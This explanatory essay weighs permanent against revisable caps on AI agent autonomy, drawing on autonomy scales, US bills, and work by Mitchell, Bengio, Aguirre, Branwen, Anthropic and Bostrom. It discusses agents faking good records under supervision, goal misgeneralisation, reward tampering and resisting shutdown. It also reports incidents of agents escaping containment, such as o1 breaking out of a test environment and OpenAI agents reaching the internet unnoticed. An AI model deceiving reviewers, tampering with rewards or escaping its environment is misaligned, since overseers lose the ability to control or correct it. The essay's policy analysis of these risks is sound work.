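# The opportunity cost of permanently capping AI agent autonomy

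## What a permanent cap is and how its cost is counted

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. The people who build and use agents decide how much of this the agent does alone. They often require a sign-off for certain actions, which means a person must approve the specific action before the agent takes it.

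A permanent cap is a rule that a class of actions always needs sign-off, no matter how good an agent's record is. The class may be narrow, such as payments above a certain sum, or it may include every action of any consequence. A revisable cap requires the same sign-off, but its makers can relax it if evidence of safety becomes good enough. The two rules have the same effect until an agent has worked for a long time without a serious fault and someone proposes to stop checking it.

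### The person's role

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person's involvement, which is different from its capability. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it works through sums all day unsupervised. The essay sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user and illustrates each level with the same request for a research report.

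| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches or code and acts only when invoked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the tasks and work in parallel; the user can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for preferences and direction; the user can pause it and request changes |
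| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles, such as a missing password, or for sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

A permanent cap requires a person to act as approver, or in a more active role, for the actions it covers. The agent can never run at level 5 for those actions, though it may still do so when it is only reading files.

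The scheme needs two changes before it can describe a cap. First, a cap has to specify that the user is a person. The scheme's "user" may be another AI system, so an agent whose requests go to a second agent for approval would count as level 4 with no human involved. Second, the user can't be the one who decides which actions need approval. At level 4 the user chooses them beforehand, whereas under a cap a developer, an employer or a legislature draws up the list and the user cannot shorten it. The essay leaves open how an agent can reliably tell that an action is consequential. This is a practical problem for any cap, because an agent that misjudges a grave action as trivial will act without review, even though it hasn't disobeyed any instruction.

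The essay also proposes autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. Each certificate would set a revisable ceiling for one set of tools in one setting, and a developer who changed either would have to submit a new case.

### Why make it permanent

People usually extend trust to new employees and machines through earned autonomy, widening permissions step by step as evidence of reliability builds up. The case against doing this with highly capable agents rests on the limits of what a clean record can prove.

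If a careless agent has a 1 in 100 chance of doing visible harm with each action, its chance of completing 1,000 actions without doing any is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record therefore almost rules out carelessness. But an agent with bad aims will complete the same 1,000 actions as cleanly as one with good aims if it understands that it would lose its freedom later by misbehaving early. Because both agents produce the same record, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. An observer who put the odds of bad aims to good aims at 1 to 49 before the trial should keep them there afterwards, even after a million more clean actions.

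None of this shows that any given agent has such aims. Conduct is also not the only possible evidence, since researchers may learn to read an agent's aims from its internal workings, or to build tests that the agent cannot tell from real work. Supporters of permanent caps and supporters of revisable ones disagree largely over whether such evidence could ever be good enough. Both are concerned with a tail risk, meaning a harm of low probability and very large size, such as permanent loss of human control over AI. If a single failure could be irreversible, tightening a cap only after the first failure would be too late.

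### Bans and pauses are different rules

A cap restricts what an agent may do without approval but does not reduce its abilities. Most of the strict proposals before the US Congress instead restrict which systems may exist at all.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders earlier that month, described a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, defined superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later bill text is somewhat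 narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause applies to systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

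The bill also covers AI short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

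A system that falls under this ban would be illegal even if a person were available to approve each of its actions. The sponsors have a reason to target capability, since a sign-off rule can't stop actions that never reach a reviewer. Sanders's office cites an episode in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

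Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a different bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), who relied on a CNBC report and had not seen the bill's text, writes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. This comes closer to a rule about autonomy, because the ban depends partly on whether a person is involved. But it is not permanent, since it would last only until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity.

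Neither bill looks close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the Sanders bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, and neither Sanders's nor Khanna's was among them. The MONITOR Act would require approval once, before a developer releases an advanced model, whereas a cap requires approval of the model's actions for as long as it runs.

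The closest proposal in Congress to a true cap is the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three House members introduced in July. It would forbid US forces to kill deliberately with AI-enabled weapons unless there is "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", in the words of *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Either condition would be enough, and oversight can mean much less than sign-off on each strike.

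A ban, a pause and a cap forfeit value differently over time. Suppose a system would produce a steady value *v* each year. A permanent ban forfeits *v* every year, while a pause of *T* years forfeits *vT* in total. A permanent cap forfeits a fraction *f* of *v* every year, so its total loss exceeds the pause's after *T/f* years. With a two-year pause and a cap that forfeits 5% of the system's value, this takes 40 years. The cap's opportunity cost is easy to underrate because, while the pause lasts, the cap forfeits far less per year than the pause or the ban.

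### Compared with what?

The opportunity cost of a rule is the value of the best alternative given up by choosing it. People who argue about caps often pick different alternatives, so they can reach opposite answers from the same facts.

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions a week, each worth $100, and on average one action a week does $50,000 of damage. If a person must approve every action, each review costs $15, made up of $5 for the reviewer's time and $10 for the delay. The reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions stopped, is 80%. Alternatively, an automated check costs 10 cents per action and passes the most doubtful 5% to a person at $15 each, for a combined catch rate of 70%.

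| Arrangement | Checking and delay | Expected damage | Net weekly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Sign-off on every action | $15,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 |
| Automated check, 5% to a person | $850 | $15,000 | $84,150 |

The cap yields $25,000 a week more than an agent with no checks, but $9,150 a week less than the automated check. Its opportunity cost is $9,150 a week, because opportunity cost is measured against the best alternative. This figure depends heavily on how well the automated check works. If the combined catch rate fell below about 52%, the cap would be the best of the three arrangements and would have no opportunity cost.

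The table covers only ordinary damage. A one-in-a-million weekly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe adds $1 million a week to the expected damage, far more than any other number in the table. The comparison then depends mostly on how much each arrangement lowers that chance, which is much harder to measure than a reviewer's wage.

Making a cap permanent adds an opportunity cost beyond that of requiring sign-off. As long as the evidence would not justify relaxing the rule, a permanent cap costs no more than a revisable one. The extra cost in any future year is the probability that good enough evidence has arrived by then, multiplied by what relaxing the rule would have saved. Someone who thinks such evidence is impossible should estimate this cost at zero, while someone who expects it within a few years will give a high estimate and also value keeping the choice open.

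### Where the cost falls, and why it grows

The most obvious cost is delay, because work stops until a person reviews it. If requests arrive faster than people can review them, either the queue grows or approval fatigue sets in and people review less carefully.

Research deserves separate treatment because an agent can't save time by running steps in parallel when each one depends on the result of the last. An agent that runs 20 such experiments, at ten minutes each, finishes in a little over three hours. If each experiment must first wait four hours for sign-off, the series takes more than 83 hours.

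In an emergency, delay can eliminate an action's entire value. Cutting off an intruder in a computer network, for example, may be very valuable now but worthless in ten minutes. Approval given in advance for a defined type of action under defined conditions, called pre-authorisation, can preserve some of that value. A strict cap would rule out pre-authorisation because nobody has approved the specific action.

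The remaining type of cost is the loss of competitive position, which depends on what others do. A company or country that loses little in absolute terms by adopting a cap may still fall behind rivals that don't adopt one. This concern is already part of the debate over broader proposals. Roll Call reports Casar as saying that some people, including some in the tech industry, have resisted a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Cappelletti lists the possibility that China would continue while the United States slows among the central arguments against sweeping restrictions.

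All these costs tend to rise as agents improve, mainly because human sign-off takes up a growing share of the total time. If an agent takes 60 minutes to do a task and a person takes ten to sign off, the sign-off is 14% of the total. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 16 minutes, and the sign-off is 63% of it. The whole process is then only about 4.4 times faster, and no further improvement in the agent can make it more than seven times faster. Better agents also take on more valuable work, so each hour of delay forfeits more.

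The reviewer's contribution may shrink at the same time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives, as one of the few justifications for level 5, that involving a user who cannot follow complex material may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided. Sign-off would then make the work worse as well as slower. The essay presents this as a possibility and gives no measurements.

But the harm that an agent with bad aims could do also grows with its abilities, as does its skill at getting approval from a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. A rising opportunity cost therefore doesn't prove that a cap should eventually be lifted, because the danger it guards against may be rising faster.

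## The case for a cap that never lifts

If an agent becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, there may never be a good time to stop checking it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for this view, arguing that the risk to people rises with the control they give a system and that developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents. Its four authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes tools for building agents.

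### Risk and the control people give up

The scale has five levels and ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. A router picks which of several prepared paths the program takes. A model that can call tools also chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A multi-step agent decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can use only the functions a developer gave it. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

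Mitchell's scale can rank agents differently from the Knight Institute's, which is based on the user's role. An agent that writes its own code but waits for a person to approve each script before running it is at the top of Mitchell's scale but only at level 4 of the Knight Institute's. An agent that sends payments all day, unsupervised, through a function its developer wrote is at level 5 of the Knight Institute's scale but below the top of Mitchell's.

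The paper also defines its highest level of autonomy in two different ways. Its table counts any system that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, while its introduction adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents that write a program and run it to see whether it works are now ordinary products. The paper opposes most of them under the table's definition, but under the introduction's it opposes only those that can get past limits a developer has set, for example by working outside a sealed-off test environment. A permanent cap would therefore give up far more under the table's definition.

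To compare the levels, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and identified 14 values that agents may serve or harm. They judged how the benefits and risks for each value change as autonomy rises. For five values (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they found benefits and risks that weigh against each other. For the other nine, which include accuracy, privacy, safety and security, they judged that the risk rises. They based these judgements on reasoning rather than accident rates.

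Some of the nine risks come from defects in present models. When a multi-step agent makes a mistake, its later steps build on it. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. Developers can lower that chance by building better models, so these risks are as much a reason for a revisable cap as for a permanent one.

The security argument for a permanent cap would hold even if there were no defects. Below the top level of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can keep creating processes that its guardrails don't cover, because people can only write guardrails for situations they have thought of. Better models won't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a more capable agent can write a greater variety of code.

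The paper closes with an incident from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. This is good evidence for keeping people in charge of irreversible acts. But a reviewer of an agent's request often has no such independent source to check it against.

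Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with the growing benefits they list for five values. Their claim is easier to defend as a comparison with semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control and which they judge to offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sees an "enormous asymmetric benefit" in waiting. People who wait can adopt the most advanced AI later if it proves safe and still get most of its benefits, but if they go ahead and lose control, they can't get it back. Waiting does lose some of the benefit, because a person who dies of a disease can't use a cure that arrives ten years later. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

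In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), a group led by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio reaches a similar position through the precautionary principle. They argue that when a harm would be extreme and nobody can say how likely it is, people should evaluate the risk before they take it. They note that scientists have already applied the principle to research that could make pathogens more dangerous and to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

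Irreversibility alone is a reason to wait before lifting the cap, but not a reason to keep it forever. Suppose that autonomy would make the whole future 5% more valuable, that losing control would make it worthless, and that a cap removes the risk completely. Lifting the cap then has a higher expected value than keeping it if the chance of losing control is below 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. Supporters of a permanent cap must therefore also argue either that the risk will always stay too high or that nobody will ever be able to tell that it has fallen.

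The risk could stay too high even if it looked small in any one year, because a society that lifts the cap takes it again every year. At 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 90%, and of getting through a thousand years about 37%.

### What good behaviour under supervision shows

The other premise is that nobody could tell when the risk has fallen, because a clean record is weak evidence. An agent with bad aims can keep its record clean on purpose, but a clean record can also mislead without any deception by the agent. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and safety tests but different behaviour once it is in use.

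Suppose a company's purchasing agent must send every large payment to a reviewer for approval. The agent may have learnt to make payments that serve the company, or to make payments that reviewers let through. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as someone reviews each payment, so a good record under review can't show which one the agent learnt. If the company is impressed by that record and lifts the cap by removing the reviewer, the two goals will lead to different behaviour.

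The company could test for this by exempting a few payments from review, telling the agent which ones, and checking them afterwards. It can take that risk because it would survive a few bad payments, but nobody can run the same test on an action whose failure would be permanent.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a theoretical result about reward, the score that developers use to train many agents. A system that purely maximises its reward does best, if it can, by taking over the mechanism that issues the reward and preventing anyone from switching it off. Such a system has an incentive to behave well while it is too weak to succeed. Real agents may not be pure maximisers, which limits how far the result applies. But one leading developer has already seen a model try, unsuccessfully, to tamper with its reward.

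Evidence about one model may not carry over to the next. The same paper cites experiments in which AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. If that pattern holds, an agent's successor would have to earn trust from the beginning and would be less likely to earn it.

### How much value needs no autonomy

A permanent cap is easier to accept if it sacrifices few of AI's benefits. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this is possible by proposing Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but doesn't act. They think an AI needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to affect the world) to be dangerous in the way they fear. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only affordance would be answering questions.

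The system would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that might explain the observed data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would then use the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer is true. The system would keep no memory of earlier questions, which would make it harder for a hidden long-term plan to form.

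Scientist AI would treat the choice of which experiment to run next, which seems to require an agent, as another question to answer. It would favour experiments with a high information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. People would carry out the experiments. For two equally likely theories, an experiment yields 0 bits of information if both predict the same result, about 0.53 bits if one gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, and 1 bit if they make opposite predictions with certainty.

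Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks some plausible reading of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. The agents could then work without human sign-off, because Scientist AI would approve their actions.

The 2025 paper sets out a research plan without results from a finished system, so it can't show how much value would remain under a cap. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software carry out the answers. A short online post, *Tools want to become agents*, explains why the AI's advice might push users to do this. When someone asks an AI for the best plan given the available resources, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well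 use it as an agent.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected general ability to come from many separate AI services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. One of these services would develop new ones. Some services would be agents, but progress wouldn't depend on building a single agent that could do everything. He compared this with how engineers already combine separate components for vision, planning and speech to build a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions.

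Drexler also suggests that human guidance might take little time per agent, because developers can pool the experience of many copies. Once a person has advised one copy about an unfamiliar situation, the others can use the advice. Advising on 10,000 such situations at five minutes each would take 833 hours for a single agent, but only 50 minutes per agent if 1,000 copies share the advice. A permanent cap removes this saving for the actions it covers, because a person must sign off again each time the same situation comes up.

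His report predates the large language models that combine translation, programming and planning in one system. Companies still adapt these models to particular tasks, much as he expected, but building a general agent no longer requires assembling hundreds of specialised parts.

Aguirre thinks people should build what he calls Tool AI. He wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but would allow strong systems with one or two of these properties, with much more care for those that have two. He writes that such tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He points to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins, which used about a 100,000th of the computation of the language model GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that existing language models could power 20 or 30 years of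 remarkable growth even if nobody trained a bigger one.

AlphaFold shows that a system that only predicts can be very valuable. But Webb's remark has little bearing on autonomy, because he was imagining a halt to building larger models, and companies could have run the existing ones as agents throughout those decades.

The claim that tools are enough is most convincing when the product is information, such as a protein structure or a translation, and least convincing when it is an action. A car that asks its owner to approve every turn is not self-driving. Bengio and colleagues accept that people might safely run such narrow agents if the agents' limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, and Aguirre would leave self-driving cars under existing rules. Both therefore exempt some actions that put lives at stake and that a cap on every consequential action would cover. These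 examples also don't establish what share of AI's value needs no autonomy.

### How long each limit would last

The four works differ in what they would limit, and few of their authors ask for "forever" in so many words.

| Authors | What they would limit | What could end the limit | Sign-off on each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code beyond set constraints | They name no condition | No; they ask for reliable overrides and clear boundaries |
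| Bengio and colleagues | General agents with human-level or greater abilities | Strong assurance that a safe design exists | No; an automated guardrail could approve actions |
| Aguirre | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Better science and governance, and a decision by humanity as a whole | Only in part; people make the key decisions and guarantees limit the rest |
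| Drexler | No general limit on agents; he expects services to weaken the incentive to build risky ones | Does not apply | No |

Mitchell and colleagues come closest to arguing for a permanent cap. They write that "humans should always maintain some level of control", even if someone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. But "some level" could mean an off-switch, which is a much weaker form of control than requiring human sign-off.

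Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and they note that people may need one to defend against a rogue system. Aguirre says that humanity may eventually choose to build "more sovereign systems". His proposed ceiling on the computation that goes into an AI system, initially 10^27 operations, is "adjustable as appropriate". Drexler sketches a world that could coexist with superintelligent agents that don't share human values, provided that people had first used AI to build strong defences.

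The strictest permanent cap, with a person approving every consequential action for all time, therefore goes further than any of these authors.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against relying on tool AIs. Under that plan, people approve and execute all of an AI's actions, which is close to a strict cap. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of Tool AI, on how similar tools and agents are. Both calculate which action would best serve some purpose, but a tool displays the result while an agent carries it out.

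Branwen replies that users want a task carried out, not just advice on how to do it. Drivers want to reach their destination more than they want good directions, and traders can't use advice that expires within microseconds. Keeping a person in the process also slows it down and may eventually make the results worse. His example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

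Branwen's second argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find, to within a thousandth, the point on a scale from 0 to 1 above which items fail a test. It needs roughly 1,000 items if they arrive at random, but only about ten if it can choose them, because it can keep testing the midpoint of the remaining range and ruling out half. He finds similar gains when systems choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, how to design the next network, or which experiment to run. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

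He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so given enough data it should perform at least as well as a tool. This compares only their performance and doesn't account for the damage an agent could do with the same freedom that makes it useful.

Events since 2025 bear out Branwen's prediction about what companies would build. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that the major AI companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, gives the same reason Branwen did, that users want agents. By 2026 OpenAI was running so many agents that individual approval is hard to imagine, judging from the episode in which more than 1,000 of them got onto the internet. Caution has slowed the trend in places, as Branwen expected.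 Early in 2025 Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because they could drain a bank account.

But demand for agents doesn't show how much users would lose under a cap, because they could still use agents that stop for approval. To measure the loss, researchers would have to give the same agent the same work twice, once alone and once with a reviewer, and compare the value of the results. Agent benchmarks usually include only the run without a reviewer. The higher scores of 2025 and 2026 show that agents have become much better at finishing work alone, but not how much of that gain would remain if a person had to approve the most serious steps.

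Branwen's prediction about learning has a more mixed record. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing what to read next, which is how a tool learns. Developers then made them better at hard problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that work. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before they answer, fit his claim that systems gain from choosing how long to compute. Bengio and colleagues cite the same models to support their own design, as a sign that working through an explanation makes predictions more coherent.

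Training of this kind also makes it harder to keep an AI from acting as an agent. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and o1 once broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. A sign-off rule has an advantage here over Scientist AI and Tool AI because it applies to the system's actions and doesn't rely on the system having no goals.

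Supporters of a cap also have a good answer to much of the learning argument. Most of the choices on Branwen's list happen inside a computation or a training run, so a rule about payments, messages or laboratory work wouldn't affect them. Scientist AI would also keep the benefit of well-chosen experiments, since it would select them and people would run them.

A cap slows work down, and the delay is greatest where choosing which tests to run helps most. A person can approve 1,000 random tests in one batch, but ten chosen tests have to wait for approval one at a time.

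The chess example is harder to answer, because a reviewer who understands less than the agent will sometimes block good actions. Still, the worst outcome in chess is a lost game, whereas a cap is meant to prevent a rare disaster. A cap can be worth having even if it makes ordinary work somewhat worse, as long as the reviewer can still recognise a disastrous action when asked to approve it.

Users' preference for agents also doesn't prove that society gains from them, because the user enjoys the speed while everyone would bear the loss of control. Aguirre would correct this partly through strict liability, which would make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for harm even if they were not at fault. But no company could pay for a permanent loss of human control, and he also wants regulation and hard limits on computation. None of these measures would remove the competitive pressure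 that Branwen describes. If agents keep outperforming tools, some people will always want to use them freely, and a permanent cap would have to withstand that pressure indefinitely.

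## The case for limits that can be relaxed

A revisable cap has to withstand pressure only until the evidence is good enough to relax it. People who favour one can accept most of the case for strict limits today. They agree that agents shouldn't take grave actions unchecked while nobody understands their aims well, and they object only to making the limits permanent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes roughly this approach. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that Claude's constitution, which shapes how the company trains its models, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for corporate security chiefs, says the company's default when it introduces agents is to "enable a small group, watch the telemetry, and then expand access", where telemetry is the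 record of what the agents do.

### How an agent would earn autonomy

Several proposals from 2026 turn earned autonomy into a procedure. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts from how employers treat a new recruit, who begins with supervised or reversible work and gets more responsibility after showing good judgement over time. An agent may ask for more authority, but it can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient or raise its own ceiling. The people in charge set the ceiling in advance, and the agent's authority rises and falls beneath it. The scheme could work under a permanent cap or a revisable one, depending on whether those people are ever willing to raise the ceiling.

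*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes granting autonomy skill by skill, so an agent that files expenses well is no closer to being allowed to sign contracts. The agent starts by only observing. After the first step up, each promotion requires evidence of competence in that skill and a recorded authorisation from a person. The agent is automatically demoted if quality falls.

*Soei* (2026) sets out five levels for coding agents. At the lowest, a person applies every change the agent suggests. At the highest, the agent merges and deploys code within a policy that people set, and people review the audit. An agent qualifies for the top level only if it leaves a signed record of where each piece of work came from and a log that others can replay. It loses that level if its results get worse, for instance after an upgrade to the underlying model. This partly addresses the worry that evidence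 about one model may not apply to the next, because a successor that does worse loses its predecessor's permissions.

These schemes mostly measure whether the agent does its work correctly, so they can detect careless agents but not capable ones with bad aims. Automatic demotion also happens only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates. To get one, a developer would submit an "autonomy case", similar to a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The certifying body would also run its own private tests. An autonomy case shows only that an agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy, not that it is safe at that level, so a developer who wanted a cap relaxed would need a safety case as well.

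### How users extend trust

Many users already give an agent more autonomy as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

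The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that growing trust was part of the reason. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

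Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

The figures are better evidence of how much users trust the agent than of how much trust it deserves, since they don't compare how much harm occurred under each style of supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is unusually easy to check. Anthropic also sells the product that such a mandate would restrict. Intervening also works only if the user acts in time. A user who is watching can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but usually can't recall a payment the agent has already sent.

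### Why "never" differs from "later"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" that if humanity could eventually settle other galaxies, each second of delay would forfeit an enormous number of possible lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any likely delay would use up almost none of that time. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, for example, 1% of it is 10 million years.

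This argument supports a cap of almost any finite length. A cap that forfeits 5% of each year's value for 1,000 years loses the equivalent of 50 years out of the billion. If it is never lifted, it loses 50 million, which by Bostrom's reckoning is as bad as adding five percentage points of existential risk. Someone can therefore take the tail risk as seriously as any supporter of a permanent cap and still think the cap should not be permanent.

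The calculation counts future lives the same as present ones. People alive today can't wait millions of years, so delay matters much more to them. Bostrom considered this case in a 2026 paper on timing.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how a permanent safety measure can lose more value than it protects. In its hypothetical example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments could respond by forming a strong world government. This would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Humanity could then expect 95% of the future's full value, compared with 99% without the world government. A permanent cap on AI agent autonomy would be an equally bad choice if it made the future 5% less valuable and removed only a 1% risk of extinction.

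The essay's suggestions include reauthorisation clauses for major international laws and treaties, which would require governments to renew them periodically. But if a cap on agents lapsed unless renewed, a deadlocked legislature could lift it by doing nothing. It would be safer for the cap to stay in force after each scheduled review unless the reviewers voted to relax it.

### Whether a cap could itself be an existential catastrophe

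In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development as existential risks. One form of this destruction is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets close to technological maturity, the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could achieve. He mentions a stable global regime that blocks further technological change as one way this could happen.

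A sign-off rule would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose humanity would reach technological maturity in 1,000 years if agents could act without sign-off, and that requiring sign-off would make progress ten times slower. Maturity would then come 9,000 years later, a delay of less than 0.001% of a billion years. Bostrom also counts a civilisation as mature if it could quickly develop and deploy the most advanced technologies but chooses not to. People who kept a cap but could repeal it would still have that choice.

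The loss could be drastic if the cap covered every consequential action and could never be repealed. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to be able to settle space with self-replicating probes. Under such a cap, a probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for each answer from Earth. One in the Andromeda galaxy would wait about five million years, so a thousand successive decisions there would take about five billion years. Unless people travelled with the probes, most of the resources that make Bostrom's future so valuable would be out of reach. A cap only on weapons or large payments would lose far less.

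So only an extremely broad cap that nobody could repeal would plausibly count as an existential catastrophe. Enforcing such a cap everywhere forever would probably also require something like the stable global regime Bostrom warns about. Narrower permanent caps can still cause losses that matter, since a 5% loss isn't drastic but was enough to make the world government a bad choice.

### What the right to decide later is worth

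Bostrom sees "great option value" in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Economists had already formalised a similar idea in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is irreversible, but an owner who leaves the land wild can still develop it later. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Henry (1974) published related work.

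The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more.

People can make an irreversible commitment about AI agents in either direction, by freeing an agent and permanently losing control of it or by adopting a cap that can never be lifted. A revisable cap is like leaving land undeveloped for now, because it keeps both options open.

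Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agent's autonomy would be safe and bring 100 in benefits, and a 70% chance that it would be unsafe and do 1,000 in harm. Freeing the agent immediately has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 1,000, or −670. A permanent cap yields 0. Under a revisable cap, people test the agent first and free it only if it passes. With a perfect test, they get the 100 whenever the agent is safe and lose nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 30.

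Real tests make mistakes. If the test wrongly passes an unsafe agent with probability *f*, the expected value is 30 − 700*f*.

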